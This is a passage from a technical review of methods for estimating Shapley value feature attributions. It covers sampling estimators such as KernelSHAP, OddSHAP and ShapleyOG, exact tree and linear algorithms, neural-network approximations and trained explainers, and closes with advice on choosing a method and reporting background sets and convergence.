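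Fumagalli and colleagues proved that pairing makes the regression fit the odd and even parts separately, so the even part can't affect the attributions. As a result, paired KernelSHAP, which fits one term per feature, gives the same attributions as a paired regression that also has a term for every pair of features. Mayer and Wüthrich had already proved that pairing gives exact answers when no interaction involves more than two features. One feature order and its reverse are then enough for any number of features.

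In principle, pairing can still be less accurate than unpaired sampling, because two paired evaluations give the regression only one useful row, their difference, while two unrelated coalitions give it two. In Fumagalli and colleagues' experiments, though, unpaired sampling was less accurate on every dataset.

Mayer and Wüthrich also compared paired KernelSHAP with paired permutation sampling, which is ApproShapley with each order followed by its reverse. In an example with ten features, permutation sampling had clearly lower variance per sample. But each of its samples takes 20 evaluations, while a KernelSHAP pair takes two. With the same number of evaluations, KernelSHAP had lower variance.

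Permutation sampling has a different advantage when a model is a sum of parts that share no features, because a single order gives the correct total attribution for each part. Mayer and Wüthrich built a five-feature example in which the first two features interact only with each other. One paired order gave the exact value for the first feature, −0.8153, whereas paired KernelSHAP gave −0.8593 after 100 samples. This advantage may help explain why unpaired ApproShapley had a quarter of KernelSHAP's variance on the blog data, where many features probably have no interactions, although pairing closed that gap.

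### Better approximations of v

KernelSHAP works well when v is close to a sum of separate feature effects. Most improvements since the review have come from either choosing coalitions better or replacing the sum with a more flexible approximation.

Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2025, keeps KernelSHAP's linear regression but changes how coalitions are sampled. KernelSHAP's weights favour very small and very large coalitions, while Leverage SHAP draws every size equally often, so that each coalition's chance of being drawn matches how much it can influence the regression.

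In Regression MSR, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025, *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*) first fit an approximation f to the sampled values of v, using a type of model whose Shapley values are quick to compute. By linearity, φ(v) = φ(f) + φ(v − f), so they estimate the Shapley values of the error, v − f, and add them to those of f. Suppose f captures the separate effects in the example, 2 and 3, but misses the interaction. Its Shapley values are (2, 3). The error is 4 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so its Shapley values are (2, 2), and the sum is (4, 5).

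The correction uses *maximum sample reuse* (MSR), in which each evaluation of v counts towards every feature's estimate, positively for features in the coalition and negatively for the others. Used alone, MSR is equivalent to the unbiased KernelSHAP, and its variance is high because it depends on the size of v. In Regression MSR, the variance depends on v − f, which is small if f fits well. To avoid bias, Witter and colleagues split the sample into ten parts and correct each fitted f only on the part that wasn't used to fit it.

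They tested a linear version and a version with boosted trees, Tree MSR, on eight datasets with 40 evaluations per feature. The table gives squared errors relative to the size of the true attributions, in millionths:

| Method | Adult (neural network) | Bike Sharing (neural network) | NHANES (random forest) | Mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree MSR | 17 | 620 | 0.033 | 135 |
| Leverage SHAP | 543 | 1,910 | 9.3 | 457 |
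| KernelSHAP | 1,570 | 2,810 | 13 | 876 |
| Permutation sampling | 4,260 | 5,870 | 27 | 1,480 |

For datasets with 30 or more features, which have too many coalitions to enumerate, Witter and colleagues explained a random forest so that they could compute the true values from its trees. A tree-based f has an obvious advantage when the model is also made of trees, and this probably explains much of Tree MSR's 280-fold lead over Leverage SHAP on NHANES. But Tree MSR also beat Leverage SHAP on three of the four smaller datasets, where the model was a neural network, so the method doesn't depend on the explained model being tree-based.

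Tree MSR can do worse than KernelSHAP when there are few evaluations, because the trees then fit v badly. The linear version's average error was only 17% higher than Leverage SHAP's, so using an unbiased estimator now means losing much less accuracy than it did with Covert and Lee's version.

PolySHAP, from 2026, adds interaction terms to the regression instead. The number of terms is a problem, since 79 features form 79,079 groups of three. OddSHAP, which Fumagalli and colleagues built on their proof, discards every term in the even part of v. It then fits boosted trees to find the largest odd interactions and adds only those to the regression. With fewer than ten evaluations per feature, it can't fit even the linear terms reliably, so it uses the trees alone.

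On eight models with about 100 evaluations per feature, OddSHAP had an average rank of 1.5, ahead of Regression MSR at 2.6 and Leverage SHAP at 3.25. On NHANES, its error was about a quarter of Regression MSR's. Regression MSR was slightly more accurate on the two neural networks, a text classifier and an image classifier. Another estimator, which assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero, did very well on most of the tree models but badly on both neural networks. This is a good reason not to assume that the review's XGBoost rankings apply to deep models.

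### Choosing coalitions from earlier results

All of these methods fix their sampling scheme before evaluating v, except adaptive allocation, which uses observed values only to decide how many samples each feature gets. *Adaptive coalition selection* uses observed values to decide which coalition to evaluate next.

*ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts v for every coalition and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The model assumes that two coalitions have similar values if they contain nearly the same features. It estimates from the data how much each feature matters to that similarity, so coalitions that differ only in an unimportant feature count as almost identical. Because Shapley values are a linear function of v, the model also gives their uncertainty in closed form. At each step, ShaplEIG evaluates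 the coalition expected to reduce this uncertainty most, then refits the model.

The refitting is slow. A run of 2,048 evaluations could take up to 23 hours, excluding the time spent evaluating v, so ShaplEIG suits problems where each evaluation is itself very slow, such as when it requires retraining a model without certain features. Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, made ShaplEIG 233 to 1,634 times faster with about the same accuracy on average. ShapleyOG models only the odd part of v and selects coalitions in complementary pairs. It also refits its model only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. On a crime dataset with 101 features, these changes cut the overhead from 18 hours to less than a minute.

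Rundel and colleagues compared ShapleyOG with six non-adaptive methods on 15 problems with 13 to 111 features, including language and vision models. ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. OddSHAP came second and sometimes needed about twice as many evaluations to match ShapleyOG's accuracy. ShapleyOG ranked first at every budget on all five problems with more than 20 features. It did worse on some problems with fewer features, with an average rank of about 3 on a forest-fire dataset with 13 features, and Rundel and colleagues don't know why.

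These rankings come from a small group of researchers. Witter co-wrote the papers on Leverage SHAP, Regression MSR, OddSHAP and ShapleyOG, and Fumagalli co-wrote those on PolySHAP, OddSHAP and both adaptive methods. The gains are large, and the tests cover more kinds of model than the review's did, but a comparison by outside researchers would be useful.

Whether ShapleyOG is worth using depends on how long v takes to evaluate. At 0.01 seconds per evaluation, OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner. At 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG is more accurate for the same total time. With 8,192 evaluations on a large problem, ShapleyOG's overhead is about 15 minutes, roughly as long as the evaluations take at 0.1 seconds each. A boosted-tree model makes a single prediction in far less than 0.1 seconds. But marginal values with 100 background rows require 100 predictions for each v(S), so a model that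 takes a millisecond per prediction needs 0.1 seconds per evaluation, unless it can process the rows together.

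## What can be computed faster for particular models, and what should users choose and report?

Model-agnostic estimators work with any model, but their estimates have sampling error. Algorithms that use the structure of a linear model, a tree or a neural network are usually much faster, and for some models they are exact.

### Linear models

In a linear model, replacing a feature's value changes the output by the same amount whichever coalition the feature joins, so averaging over coalitions is unnecessary. This is why the marginal values in the loan example were βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). LinearSHAP computes this formula, taking the mean μᵢ from the background set. Only the mean of the background set matters, so a single baseline at the mean gives the same attributions as the full set.

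Conditional values require an assumption about the data. The average prediction of a linear model equals its prediction for the average input, so the calculation needs only the mean of the absent features given the present ones. Correlated LinearSHAP assumes the data are Gaussian and computes this mean from the Gaussian formula. The attributions are then a fixed linear function of the explicand, and its coefficients are sums over every coalition. The algorithm estimates these coefficients once by sampling, and each later explanation takes almost no time. As Chen and colleagues point out, the result is biased if the data are not Gaussian, which they rarely are. The sampling error in the coefficients also carries over into every explanation.

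### Why trees can be explained exactly

We can write the running example, with values of 0, 2, 3 and 9, as a tree that splits on x₁ and then on x₂. The explicand is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). Every input ends in one leaf, so v is the sum of four games, one per leaf. Each game is worth the leaf's value if the mixed input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. Shapley values are linear, so we can calculate them for each leaf's game and add them up.

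Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, give four rules for working out which coalitions reach a leaf. At each split on the way down:

- If only the explicand's value leads towards the leaf, the feature must be present.
- If only the baseline's value leads towards it, the feature must be absent.
- If both do, the split imposes no condition.
- If neither does, no coalition reaches the leaf.

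Suppose a leaf with value w needs p features to be present and a features to be absent. In a random order, a feature that must be present earns w if it arrives after the other p − 1 and before all a of the features that must stay out. The probability of that is (p − 1)! a!/(p + a)!. A feature that must be absent loses w if it is the first of its group to arrive and all p are already there, which has probability p! (a − 1)!/(p + a)!. With two features and one condition on each, every probability is ½:

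| Leaf value | Condition | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | both absent | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | x₁ present, x₂ absent | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | x₁ absent, x₂ present | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | both present | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | | 4 | 5 |

The work now depends on the number of leaves instead of the number of coalitions. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves, each with conditions on at most six features, even if the data have 79.

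### Two algorithms called TreeSHAP

*Interventional TreeSHAP* does this calculation for every row of the background set, averages the results, and sums the averages across the trees of an ensemble. It gives exact marginal values for that background set in time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of rows.

*Path-dependent TreeSHAP* needs no background set. When it reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. For a tree with L leaves and depth H, it takes O(LH²) time. Chen and colleagues classify it as a biased estimator of conditional values, and the bias can be large.

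Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. In the training data, 40% of rows are (1, 1), 40% are (0, 0), 10% are (1, 0) and 10% are (0, 1). For the explicand (1, 1), the true conditional Shapley values are 0.3 for each feature. If the tree splits on x₁ first, the algorithm handles the coalition {x₁} correctly because it follows the x₁ = 1 branch, where 80% of the rows have x₂ = 1. But for {x₂}, it weights the x₁ = 1 branch by the overall share of rows with x₁ = 1, which is 50%, when the share among rows with x₂ = 1 is 80%. The resulting attributions are 0.45 for x₁ and 0.15 for x₂. A tree that splits on x₂ first makes the same predictions, but its attributions are 0.15 for x₁ and 0.45 for x₂.

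The algorithm also gives no credit to a feature that no tree splits on. Unlike true conditional values, it therefore can't be used to detect that the model relies on a proxy for a characteristic it leaves out, even though the review's table lists the algorithm as conditional.

### Faster tree algorithms

Many analysts chose the path-dependent version because the interventional one was slow. Explaining n inputs against m background rows took time proportional to n × m. PLTreeShap, from 2023, reduced this to n + m, and Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, WOODELF, also scales with n + m. Background rows that satisfy the same splits on the path to a leaf have the same effect at that leaf, so WOODELF counts how many rows share each pattern of splits. It then computes the attributions for each pattern an explicand could have and looks up each explicand's pattern.

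Nadel and Wettenstein tested it on a network-intrusion dataset with about 3 million inputs to explain, 4.9 million background rows and 127 features. The model had 100 trees of depth 6.

| Method | Time for marginal values |
|---|---|
| shap package, ordinary processor | 8 years (estimated) |
| GPUTreeSHAP, graphics card | 3 months (estimated) |
| PLTreeShap, ordinary processor | 44 minutes |
| WOODELF, ordinary processor | 162 seconds |
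| WOODELF, graphics card | 16 seconds |

Chen et al. also mention that the shap package used at most 100 background rows. It took the first 100 rows of any larger set without warning, so an analyst who passed in 45,000 rows and reported a background of 45,000 would have been wrong.

WOODELF's table of patterns grows as 3 to the power of the tree depth, and on a machine with 50 GB of memory the method failed beyond depth 15. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduced the growth to roughly 2 to the power of the depth, which makes trees of depth 21 feasible. On a fraud dataset with trees of depth 12, it cut the running time from 58 minutes to under 2.

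Numerical integration has also made the path-dependent version faster. The method starts from the same integral over q as multilinear extension sampling. In the running example, the expected contribution of x₁ was 2 + 4q, a straight line, so its integral equals its value at q = ½, which is 4. For a path with d different features, the expected contribution is a polynomial of degree at most d − 1. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a weighted sum of the polynomial's values at n chosen points, is exact up to degree 2n − 1.

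Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, used quadrature mainly to control rounding error. An earlier fast algorithm, Linear TreeSHAP, had errors up to 10¹⁵ times larger than theirs. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, use eight quadrature points for every tree. This is exact for paths with up to 16 different features, and on deeper trees they found no practical benefit from more points. On 12 XGBoost models, their CPU code ran between 1.06 and 10.6 times as fast as TreeSHAP, with a median of 3.8. XGBoost has merged the CPU version, and the shap package calls XGBoost's code for path-dependent values, so many users will get the speedup without doing anything. The new code computes the same quantity as before, so the values still depend on split order.

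*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same integral to any model that multiplies together one factor per feature, or that adds up such products. These models include trees, Cox models for survival data, regressions with a log link and some kernel methods. The method computes exact baseline or marginal Shapley values. For a survival model with 396,065 features, an exact explanation took about five minutes on a graphics card, and allowing an integration error of one in a million cut this to 0.36 seconds. The review's short list of models with exact, fast attributions is therefore out of date. Logistic regression is additive in the log odds and multiplicative in the odds, so LinearSHAP and QuadraSHAP can each explain it exactly and give different numbers. A report should therefore say which output it explains.

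### Neural networks

Chen and colleagues found no unbiased model-specific method for standard neural networks, and no model-specific method, biased or unbiased, for estimating these networks' conditional values. The methods they describe approximate baseline or marginal values, and each is biased by its assumptions.

*DeepLIFT* compares the network's activations for the explicand with those for a baseline. It passes the difference in output back through the layers, dividing it among the inputs to each unit so that the total is preserved. Under its Rescale rule, each input's share is proportional to how much it changed the unit's weighted sum. Suppose a single unit outputs 2x₁ + x₂ − 2 when this is positive and 0 otherwise, and that the explicand is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The output is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Neither feature changes the output alone, so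 the Shapley values are ½ each. DeepLIFT gives x₁ two thirds and x₂ one third, because x₁ has twice the weight. These attributions still add up to the correct total, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

*DeepSHAP* averages such attributions over many baselines to approximate marginal values, and it has the same bias. It is still popular because the computation it needs is only roughly proportional to the size of the network times the number of baselines. The Rescale rule can also pass attributions through a pipeline that combines linear, tree and deep models.

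*DASP* (Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation) averages over coalition sizes. For each size, it treats the input from a random coalition as a normal random variable and carries its mean and variance through the network. It assumes the inputs to each unit are independent, but inside the network they aren't, because units in one layer share inputs from the layer before. DASP had lower bias than DeepLIFT in an empirical study, but it needs up to about d² model evaluations. Its original version handles only a few types of layer and assumes a baseline of zero.

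*ShapNets* change the network instead. Each hidden unit gets only a few inputs, typically two to four, so all its coalitions can be evaluated quickly. A Shallow ShapNet has one hidden layer, and its baseline Shapley values can be computed exactly because of linearity. A Deep ShapNet stacks several layers and computes attributions one layer at a time. This introduces bias, since the layers' Shapley values do not generally combine into those of the whole network.

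The review's text lists LinearSHAP and interventional TreeSHAP as the only unbiased model-specific methods, but its table also marks Shallow ShapNets as unbiased. The table is correct. However, Shallow ShapNets predict less accurately than other deep models, and they can't be used to explain an existing network.

### Training a network to produce the attributions

*FastSHAP* (2021) moves computation from explanation to training. It trains a second network, the *explainer*, to take an input and output all its attributions in a single pass. Training doesn't require true Shapley values. It uses KernelSHAP's weighted regression, but fits one network to many inputs by minimizing the average error. Although a perfect explainer would output exact Shapley values, a real one has some error, which changes from one training run to the next, and a user can't reduce it for one important case by drawing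 more samples. Covert, Kim and Lee later used the same kind of training for vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches.

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, found that the explainer can be trained more simply, by ordinary regression on quick, noisy estimates of the attributions. If each label comes from a single random order, it is either (2, 7) or (6, 3) in the running example, and a network that minimises squared error over many such labels learns their average, (4, 5). Random error in the labels slows down training but doesn't change what the network should learn, whereas bias makes it learn the wrong average.

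They tested this on ImageNette, a set of photographs, with each image divided into 196 patches. They trained a vision transformer to predict attributions, using one noisy KernelSHAP estimate per image as the label. For reference values, they ran KernelSHAP with a million samples. The transformer was much more accurate than its labels, even when those came from only 512 samples. Its error was similar to KernelSHAP's with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image, about ten times as many as the labels had used.

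The fairest comparison gave both approaches the same amount of computation. KernelSHAP alone used 2,440 samples per image, while the trained explainer used 2,257 per image plus the computation for training. The trained explainer had lower error for every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images, and its advantage grew with dataset size. FastSHAP was about as accurate for the same computation. Labels from SGD-Shapley gave poor results, which supports the review's claim that this estimator is biased, although Covert and Lee worked on both papers.

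Any unbiased estimator can supply the labels, so the more accurate ones published since 2024 should further reduce the computation this approach needs. However, it is hard to predict how many samples the labels need for a given accuracy. In 2026, Kim, Lee and others proposed SurrogateSHAP, a related shortcut for text-to-image models. It assigns credit to contributors instead of input features. Like some other methods, it trains a tree model to imitate a complex system and then explains the tree.

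### Choosing a method

Chen and colleagues give their practical advice by type of data. It can be arranged as a sequence of decisions, with some changes for newer work:

1. Decide what the attribution is for, since this settles the choice between marginal values (how the model works) and conditional values (which features carry information).
2. Consider the type of model. For tabular data the review recommends tree ensembles, because they predict well and are easy to explain. Exact marginal values with a large background set are now affordable, so speed is no longer a good reason to choose path-dependent TreeSHAP. For a neural network, a trained explainer makes sense if there are at least a few hundred inputs to explain, and a sampling estimator if there are only a few.
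3. Reduce the number of features if it is large. Analysts can drop features that hardly vary or that duplicate others, ideally before training the model. They can also group pixels into regions or words into sentences. L-Shapley and C-Shapley save time on images and text by considering only coalitions of neighbouring features, at the cost of some bias. If sampling is still necessary, OddSHAP and ShapleyOG are now stronger candidates than the estimators in the review's benchmark.
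4. Check how much data there is. Conditional values need many rows. With few, the review suggests assuming a distribution such as the Gaussian or using marginal values. TabPFN is a newer option, with uneven results so far.
5. Look at the correlations. If they are strong, it is worth comparing marginal and conditional values. In images a single pixel may mean little by itself, so methods that explain higher-level concepts may be more useful.
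6. Use causal knowledge if there is any. With a credible causal graph, causal or asymmetric Shapley values may be better than conditional ones.
7. Ask whether absence has a natural meaning. A language model can often run with words deleted or masked, which takes one evaluation per coalition. Grey or blurred patches do the same job for images. Chen and colleagues find these substitutes somewhat dissatisfying but accept them where each evaluation is expensive.

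For some purposes, users may do better not to use Shapley values. One common test of a feature ranking checks whether the top features produce a high prediction on their own and whether the prediction falls without them. Li and colleagues prove that every linear attribution method, including Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing when comparing some pairs of feature sets on this measure. Their alternative for trees optimises the measure directly and did significantly better in their experiments.

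### What to report

Chen and colleagues ask users to report the removal approach, the background set and the estimation strategy for every analysis. If the strategy involves sampling, users should also discuss convergence, and software should check for it automatically. Chen and colleagues suggest future software could keep sampling until further samples are very unlikely to change the order of the features. A small standard deviation does not guarantee a stable order when two attributions are close.

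Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much the order of features can change. They explained five kinds of model on four tabular datasets, repeating each explanation with five different background sets of 100 rows. They counted how often the top three features of two runs differed by more than a threshold, which they set using randomly perturbed rankings. For a transformer trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 49% of comparisons exceeded the threshold when the background rows were chosen at random, and the top feature differed in 43%. Almost no comparison exceeded the separate threshold for distance between the attributions, so a user who looked only at the size of the changes would have thought the explanations were stable. Rankings also changed between runs for confident predictions.

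The credit dataset has ten features, so the budget of 1,024 coalitions covers every possible subset. With the model fixed, the disagreement must therefore have come from the choice of background rows. A convergence check on the sampled coalitions would not have revealed this problem. An analyst could follow the review's rule, reporting marginal values from KernelSHAP with 100 random training rows and full convergence, and still publish a top feature that would have been different with another 100 rows. The rule should also require analysts either to use all the available rows or to show that the result holds for a new random sample. For tree models, algorithms such as WOODELF make using all the rows practical.

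The study is also evidence against the review's suggestion to choose a small background set by k-means clustering. Clustering made repeated runs agree much more closely with each other, but their values were far from those computed with the full background set. For a decision tree on the credit data, 89% of the explanations using clustered backgrounds differed from the full-background explanation by more than the top-three threshold, compared with 6% of those using random rows.

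Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of results over several runs, including changes in rank. This can be slow. In one case, explaining 9,000 predictions took about 24 hours on a graphics card. Exact attributions wouldn't remove all the variation. On the smaller datasets, retraining the model with a different random seed generally changed the explanations more than changing the background rows.

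Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item reporting checklist for a wider range of methods. They argue that every such method depends on up to five choices, which studies should state: the value function, the reference input, the path between reference and explicand, the distribution of perturbed inputs, and the rule for passing credit through a network. The first two largely match the review's removal approach and background set. The path matters for gradient-based methods outside the review's scope. For DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, it is useful to report the credit rule as well as the method, because the Rescale rule and its alternative, RevealCancel, can divide the same prediction differently.
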